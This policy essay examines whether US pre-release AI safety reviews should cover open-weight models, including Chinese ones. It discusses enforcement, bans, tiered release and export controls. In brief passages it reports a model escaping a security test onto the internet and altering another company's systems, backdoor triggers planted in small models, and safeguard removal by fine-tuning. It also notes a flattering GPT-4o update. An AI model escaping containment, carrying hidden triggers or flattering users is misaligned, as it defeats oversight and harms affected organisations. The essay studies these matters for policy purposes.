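In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that any reason for the government to check closed models applies equally to open ones. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because of a misconfiguration and then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to let the company test that version less rigorously for that reason.

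Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting Chinese models enter the American market if they pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control that American models would have to pass.

Some politicians would restrict models by country of origin instead. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. Such a rule is easier to apply because the models don't have to be tested. But it would exclude harmless Chinese models and wouldn't restrict a dangerous one from an American or French company.

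The leading closed developers favour capability tests. Anthropic supports safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to Just Security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants mandatory rules based on capability, with evaluations before deployment. Both companies have a commercial interest in rules that bind their open-weight competitors.

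A bill's threshold can determine whether it covers open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the government shut down dangerous systems. It covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them, so the bill may not cover its model. A threshold based on what the model can do would avoid this problem.

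### How enforcement would work

The two articles leave much of the procedure open, but a review of this kind would need roughly five steps.

1. **Submission.** The developer gives reviewers the model before release. A Chinese developer would have a reason to cooperate if American companies could not otherwise host its model. If it refused, an American host that wanted to sell access could submit the published file instead.
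2. **Testing.** CAISI, licensed private auditors or an industry body measures the model's dangerous abilities.
3. **Decision.** The reviewer clears the model, asks for changes or fails it.
4. **Distribution.** If the model fails, Hugging Face has to remove the weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have to stop offering it.
5. **Withdrawal.** If later tests find a flaw that the first ones missed, the same companies have to drop a model they had been allowed to offer.

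Proposals differ most on the second step. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That seems unworkable for a laboratory in Beijing. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations, which could download and test open-weight models themselves.

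Just Security cites the government's preliminary tests of Kimi K3 as proof that Americans can review a Chinese model. It also notes that China already makes developers submit models before offering them to the Chinese public. That screening enforces Chinese content rules, so it is a precedent for conditions on market access but provides little information about safety.

Reviewers would have little time if a foreign developer did not cooperate. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it released the model through its own service. Until then, outsiders could send the model requests but could not alter its weights to see what it would do without its safeguards.

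Reviewing an open-weight model after its weights are published could still preserve the closed models' lead among customers of American hosts. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model normally matches a closed one after 120 days, and each needs a 60-day review. The closed model goes on sale on day 60. The Chinese developer publishes its weights on day 120, but American hosts cannot sell access until day 180, so their customers wait 120 days after the closed release. Someone who downloads the weights on the day of publication waits only 60 days.

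### What hosts would have to check

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A host could easily identify an exact copy of a model that failed review by checking the file's hash against a list of failed models' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

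Altered copies are much harder to catch, because a user who compresses or fine-tunes a model creates a file with a new hash and can upload it under a new name. Hugging Face can already struggle to find models that break its rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, though a single comparison takes little compute. A host that only had to check new uploads against a short list of models that had failed review would need far fewer. The tests still have trouble with models that someone has merged with others or disguised.

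A workable law might require hosts to automatically block exact copies of models that failed review, check whether the most popular uploads are derived from one, and remove other derived models when someone reports them. If the law punished a host for every disguised copy, small hosts would probably stop accepting uploads from strangers.

The law would also have to cover products built on a model that fails review. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, first published by Lawfare). If a base model failed a review after a company had built on it, regulators would have to decide whether the company could keep selling its version.

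### What a ban could and could not stop

| How someone gets a failed model | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|
| American hosting provider | Access ends quickly |
| Download from Hugging Face | The easiest source disappears, but copies elsewhere remain |
| Company running the model on its own machines | Legal risk deters most companies, though officials would rarely detect the use |
| Private copy downloaded earlier | Almost none |
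| Host or download site abroad | None without help from another government |

The main objection comes from the technology writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes. Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still obtain them. He argues that a ban would push models that fail review onto the fringes of the internet, where ordinary companies would not want to use them. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and he wants China and the United States to cooperate on the most dangerous models.

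His comparison with guns is only partly convincing, because one copy of a model file can supply any number of people. But hardware requirements weaken this objection for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people would have to rent servers to run the model. A cloud company can refuse to offer Kimi K3, but it may not be able to tell what a customer runs on a rented server. Some smaller models run on a personal device, though, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

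Ordinary customers would mostly obey a ban. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all described their use of Chinese models to congressional investigators, according to Uren, and DoorDash already verifies its model files with hashes. Companies that careful are unlikely to run an illegal model to save money. But a ban would then best control the customers who add the least danger by switching to open-weight models.

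**Defenders** could lose a tool they need. If GLM-5.2 had failed a review, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used it to investigate the break-in on its servers. Regulators would have to exempt security teams from a ban before an attack, since a company cannot wait for permission during one.

**People who intend harm** would lose access if they rely on a hosted service, but a ban would barely affect those skilled enough to find a copy of the model and rent a server abroad. In the earlier example, all malicious users leave closed models, and those who switch to open ones do four times as much harm. If half of them switch, the leakage rate is 200%. If a ban on hosting reduced that share to a quarter, the rate would fall to 100% and vetting would break even. Nobody has measured how much a ban would reduce switching.

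A ban would also affect people who were misusing open models before any vetting began. The leakage rate does not include them. If some of them gave up after losing an easy source, reviewing open models would reduce harm even if vetting closed models had pushed nobody toward open ones.

### Why open weights need a harder test

A reviewer can test a closed model together with the filters that its developer runs. With an open-weight model, the reviewer has to assume that someone will remove every safeguard that can be removed. A realistic test would:

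1. measure the model as the developer intends to publish it;
2. remove its refusal training and measure it again;
3. fine-tune it on material about hacking or biology, as an attacker might;
4. give it search, programming and other tools;
5. base the decision on the most dangerous version.

Developers rarely report such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only one developer, OpenAI, had reported tests in which it deliberately altered its model. No such tests were reported for the four families from Chinese developers or universities. The survey covers only documentation, so some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

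There is also no agreed way to run these tests. Fine-tuning is the best-studied attack, but people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing it. A model that resists one method may fail against another, and testing every combination would cost too much.

Open-weight models also cannot be recalled after release. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake that reviewers discover later, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Attackers will also keep finding better ways to use published weights, so reviewers have to allow for abilities that nobody can elicit yet.

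A single threshold would therefore give different results for open and closed models. If two models were equally good at hacking, the closed one might pass because its filters block most attacks, while the open one failed. I think this is consistent, because in both cases the reviewer asks what the public could do with the model after release, though critics could call it discrimination against open models.

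Testing the altered model also addresses the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy responds that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, including by fine-tuning. That response is weaker because the developer of a closed model can monitor and stop fine-tuning on its own service.

A review would cover only the exact file tested. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden flaw by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. It also reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that a model is the one its developer published before testing its behaviour. A host could use the same kind of signature to prove that it was running the version that passed.

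### Safeguards that survive publication

The most promising lasting safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers do this by filtering the training data, for example to remove papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one study, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

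A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer. This would be a serious weakness for models that can search the web. Casper and colleagues suspect that training in a subject would still make a model better at searching for information about it, as expertise does for people, but they know of no test of this on large models.

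Hacking skills are harder to filter out because the knowledge that lets a model find and exploit a flaw also helps it repair one, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider the value of filtering for such skills an open question. This is a major limitation, since the strongest evidence of danger from 2026's open models concerns hacking.

Developers can also train a finished model to resist alteration. Researchers who propose these defences often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked them, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a tenfold improvement might not stop a determined attacker.

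A developer whose model failed a biology test could therefore filter the training data, retrain the model and try again. There would be no reliable fix for a model that failed a hacking test, so its developer might have to delay publication or limit who could get the weights.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of access between open and closed. Most models would stay fully open. For the riskiest of the useful models, developers would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security they had checked, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying the weights.

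Giving approved researchers access through a sandbox seems much safer than letting them download the model, since a single leaked copy would make it available to everyone. Licence terms are unlikely to prevent leaks. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. But a sandbox lets its operator see the work done in it, so a security team with confidential evidence from an attack might still need its own copy of the model.

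Developers could also use these levels as stages, starting with a small group and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation they examined. Z.ai has since tried staged release with GLM-5.3, but its two-week stage with selected partners left little time to learn how other people would misuse the model.

Identity checks, monitoring and servers cost money, and a developer that gives its models away may earn little to pay for them. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

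### The case against restricting open models

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the strongest case against these restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Those measures include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA and security fixes by cybersecurity firms. Both protect people no matter which model an attacker uses.

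The AI Frontiers article argues that restrictions would make everyone depend on a few large companies for the best AI, which it calls "digital feudalism". Users would have to rent models they could not inspect, adapt or run privately. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. A review limited to the most capable models would exempt nearly all of these, but the article's main concern is the loss of open models at the frontier.

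The burden would also fall more heavily on open developers, who can't control what people do with their weights and could face uncertain liability for it. A closed developer can comply with a new rule by changing its service. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The draft Great American AI Act, for instance, would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But an exemption based on revenue would let a small company publish a dangerous model without a review. Free government testing would be a better way to help small developers.

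Banning open-weight models that fail review would also limit safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent scientists study the safety of a model near the frontier. If foreign scientists could still download a model banned in the United States, the ban would hold back American safety research in particular.

The 2026 hacking tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 weaken the AI Frontiers article's claim, reasonable in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The test results do not prove that open models have increased real attacks, but they make a hacking test much easier to justify. There is less comparable evidence for biology, so the article's demand for proof before restrictions is more persuasive there.

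AI Frontiers also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and make developers share the findings and document their decision. It therefore disagrees with MacCarthy mainly about what should happen when a model does badly. MacCarthy would ban the model, while AI Frontiers would restrict it only on strong evidence.

If Congress passed a ban, courts might limit it. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department refused to let him share an encryption program. A district court ruled that his source code was speech and that requiring permission to publish it was unconstitutional, according to Lawfare. Model weights are harder to classify as speech because, unlike source code, they are numbers that no person can read.

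Legal writers disagree about how far the same protection extends to AI. One Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions on them very hard to defend. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes this but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start. Obvious examples would be short deadlines and quick access to a court. A rule against a cloud company selling access to a model that failed review would probably be easier to defend than a rule against a developer publishing the model's weights, because the cloud rule regulates a commercial service.

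## Proposals to give users less reason to switch

Governments could limit the harm from switching while leaving open-weight models on the market, either by giving customers less reason to switch or by making switching less dangerous. Of the options, predictable reviews and early security fixes depend least on other countries. China's limits on its own open models could have a larger effect, but they were still in draft in early December 2026.

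### Short and predictable reviews

A customer who knows a new model will arrive in 30 days has little reason to rebuild its software around another one. A fixed deadline and published criteria therefore weaken the third step of the substitution argument, which is that users switch because of the restriction. Letting security teams use the model during the review weakens it further, since they have the clearest reason to switch.

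The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the current US system is arbitrary and open to political abuse. It says nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what would have made it safe enough. Cato also dislikes formal pre-approval, and expects any agency with that power to punish companies the government dislikes. But it thinks an agency acting under a statute would at least have to give technical reasons that a company could challenge, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

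Cato also predicts that companies that decline the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is better evidence of unpredictability than of such retaliation. Anthropic says it had tested the model with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe, but this cooperation didn't protect the company.

If the White House cleared one company's models quickly and delayed another's for political reasons, customers could move to the favoured company rather than to open-weight models. Open weights become more attractive when customers think any developer's models could be delayed.

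An unpredictable review can also cause more switching than a predictable one with the same average delay. Suppose an open model matches each closed model 120 days after the closed model enters review. One review system always takes 45 days. Another takes 10 days for three models in four and 150 days for the fourth, which also averages 45. Every closed model under the first system is on sale for 75 days before an open model matches it, while one in four under the second goes on sale 30 days after its open-weight equivalent. Customers who can't tell which model will face the long delay may prepare for it every time.

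The events of June 2026 fit this reasoning but are weak evidence for it. Customers waited for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had promised within weeks, while the sudden loss of Fable 5 prompted executives to discuss second suppliers. But Fable 5 customers also lost a model they were already using, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of surprise from that of losing access.

A deadline would do little if the government could still withdraw a model by export order a week after clearing it, so Congress would have to limit that power as well. A short review may also miss dangerous abilities. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said at a November event that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. If he is right, the quality of a 30-day review would depend on the government's own testing staff.

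If reviewers publish their criteria, developers could train their models to pass the test. Reviewers could reduce this risk by publishing the level of danger that would block a release while keeping the test questions secret.

### Domestic open-weight models

A second approach is to assume that customers will move to open models and to offer them a safer one. This mainly counters the fourth step of the argument, that the move raises risk.

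In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits so that they can work together against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each one has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks the schedule matters because American open releases have been voluntary and one-off, so software companies cannot plan around them.

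The laboratories might refuse. They fear that open releases would make distillation easier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A company with a valuable closed model would release a cheap open competitor to it only if it valued the antitrust protection very highly.

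If the laboratories did accept, the effect on safety would depend on how much of the new models' use came from Chinese open models and how much from closed ones. In the earlier illustration, a unit of use causes harm of 0.8 on a vetted closed model and 4 on an open-weight one. Suppose a tested American open model causes harm of 2. Each unit of use that moves to it from a Chinese open model then reduces harm by 2, while each unit that moves from a vetted closed model adds 1.2. The release reduces total harm unless more than about 1.7 units move from closed models for every unit that moves from Chinese ones.

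The usage data suggest that American open models would mostly take users from Chinese open models, not from closed ones. Lisk found much stronger competition among open models than between open and closed ones, and GLM-5.2 may have taken more of its June customers from other Chinese models than from Anthropic. But an American open model that was good and cheap enough to displace Chinese ones would also attract more users of closed models than today's open models do.

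The calculation is different for people who intend harm, because they can choose whichever model serves them best. Releasing a new American model doesn't remove any Chinese one from their options, so it can only help them or make no difference. The independent evaluation would therefore have to be strict.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a smaller obligation. Any laboratory that released a frontier model would have to publish an "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and would be trained on the same data, then distilled from the large model. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

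The small model is meant for outside scientists to study, so that they can apply what they learn to the large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found an adjustment that suppressed it. When they transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has more than 900 times as many parameters as the larger of those two.

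Analogs would add to the supply of open models but replace few Chinese ones, because Upadhyay and colleagues designed them to be too weak to compete with the full model. Some academics might use them instead of a Chinese model for safety research. But the size limit is loose. For a frontier model with 2 trillion parameters, it would allow an analog with 10 billion to 100 billion, and a well-distilled model at the top of that range could be good enough to run a help desk.

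A milder proposal in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described it similarly in early September. Promotion alone seems unlikely to win many customers while the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by nearly three months.

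### Discouraging the use of Chinese models

Other proposals would make Chinese models harder or more embarrassing to use. They are aimed at the second step of the argument, that users can readily run an open-weight alternative.

Reuters reported on 18 November 2026 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials saw this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers.

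The China FIREWALL Act's ban on government purchases would go further, and the House committees would go further still. Their report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The report also recommends barring organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models.

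Such rules could make open models noticeably less attractive to customers who comply. If a 60-day review took effect and open developers kept to their schedules, closed models would stay ahead for about 33 days for customers who could use Chinese models and about 117 days for those who could not, based on the lags Raschka measured in December.

But the rules would sort models by origin, which is a poor guide to danger. The rules would also be hard to enforce because companies can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products, as the House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges.

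Sanctions are a third possibility. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if they were found to have stolen American technology through distillation. By mid-November, it had not done so. Because such sanctions would punish a company for how it trained its model, they could remove a fairly safe distilled model from the market and miss a dangerous one trained independently.

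These measures would do little about attackers, who don't bid for federal contracts or publicly disclose their suppliers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

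The committees mainly warn against dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The risk of dependence may be a good reason to act early, but it would apply equally if Chinese models had excellent safeguards. Uren finds the committees' report vague about the security risks and points out that any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, wherever its developer is based.

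### Using the lag to prepare

Defenders can also use the months before open models catch up to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. This would weaken the fourth step of the argument, since switching to an open model does less harm if the model can hack fewer targets.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She observes that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Policies that target only the most advanced models at any given time can therefore concentrate on a few very large projects, but a policy meant to keep one fixed ability from attackers, such as breaking into a power grid, has to cover more people each year. Toner concludes that trying to contain such an ability indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive.

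She would instead treat the first appearance of a dangerous ability as a warning. Governments would help utilities rework their security, and software companies would build the new models into defensive tools before attackers had equivalent models. For biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

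In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier made the related argument that controls on the spread of AI become less feasible as more developers appear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Containing them took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they depend on enriched uranium, which is far easier to control than a file.

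Toner still supports limited efforts to delay dangerous abilities from becoming widely available, as well as better forecasts of which abilities are coming. Pre-release reviews could help with those forecasts if reviewers told defenders what they had found, but the hacking tests under the June executive order are classified, which makes sharing the findings harder.

The release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 was close to a trial of this approach. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but each one can be exploited until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. The most useful figure would be the share of those vulnerabilities for which users had installed fixes by the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

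Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also did some of this work itself, alerting organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it opened GLM-5.3's weights. An open-weight developer can therefore lengthen the buffer, though Z.ai's two weeks would have been enough only for fairly simple fixes.

Adaptation lowers total harm without necessarily lowering the leakage rate. In the earlier example with a leakage rate of 200%, vetting removes 100 units of harm from closed models and adds 200 from open ones, so harm rises by 100. If defenders had already fixed half of the weaknesses, attacks with either kind of model might do half as much damage. Vetting would then remove 50 units and add 100, so harm would rise by only 50, although the leakage rate would still be 200%.

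The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI estimates may give many defenders too little time. A cloud company can update its software in that time, but a hospital with old medical equipment may need years. Most of Toner's proposals on biology would also take years. Toner warns that very fast progress, or a new technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, could defeat the strategy.

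Smaller organisations also lack early access. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. This is a fair objection to a buffer that serves only a hundred or so large companies and agencies. But publishing an equally capable model immediately would end the buffer for everyone, so widening early access first makes more sense.

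That would take money and staff. The Senate's proposed budget for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is about $2.68 billion, an increase of $77 million, according to MeriTalk. It includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing at civilian agencies. The $5 million is small compared with the large national projects Toner has in mind.

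### Chinese limits and talks between governments

If China limited its open releases, American customers would have fewer comparable models to switch to, which would weaken the first step of the argument. China has hesitantly started to move in this direction.

By early July 2026, Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

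On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of the largest or most capable models. In ChinaTalk's interpretation, the draft would cover any model that crosses one of three thresholds (*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
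|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | None, with the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Top ten in the world for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar measures | Depends on the ranking |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the rule covers a model above the size or ranking threshold only if it was also trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger security or stability if leaked. The final wording could therefore determine whether the rule covers most leading Chinese models or only some.

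The draft may not restrict open releases much on either reading. The controls would not cover weights that are already public, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences, which Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes as "immediate approval upon filing". In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

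The proposal could even increase the supply in the short run because, as ChinaTalk notes, developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as proposed. Exporters already have to register with the ministry.

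*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the controls would not cover access through Chinese websites and developers' interfaces. If Beijing started refusing licences, some American customers might send their requests to servers in China instead. A developer would then be monitoring their use again, but that developer would answer to Chinese authorities.

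The draft's stricter rule for hacking would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Chinese developers seem to have responded already. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

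Removing hacking skills could be the most useful of these changes. A firm could still choose Kimi K3.1 Pro for its help desk, while an attacker would get less help from it. Hacking skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming, though, so it is uncertain how well this works. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

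China's draft also affects customers who want a supplier that no government can cut off. They can keep using the open weights they already have, but they now have reason to doubt that they will get the next version, and without it they could fall behind.

The United States and China also agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a November speech, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they also planned a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

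Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

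Sharing test methods is a much smaller step than agreeing to hold back models, and wider tensions between Washington and Beijing make such an agreement harder. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also told CNBC that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will be reluctant to slow its own laboratories.

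The two governments would not need identical laws, however. If each held its developers' most capable models for the same 60 days, open and closed releases would be delayed equally and the lag between them would not change. They could start by vetting models for hacking ability, since both already treat AI attacks on critical infrastructure as a security threat. France and other countries with open-weight developers would eventually have to take part, or the best unreviewed model would come from one of them.
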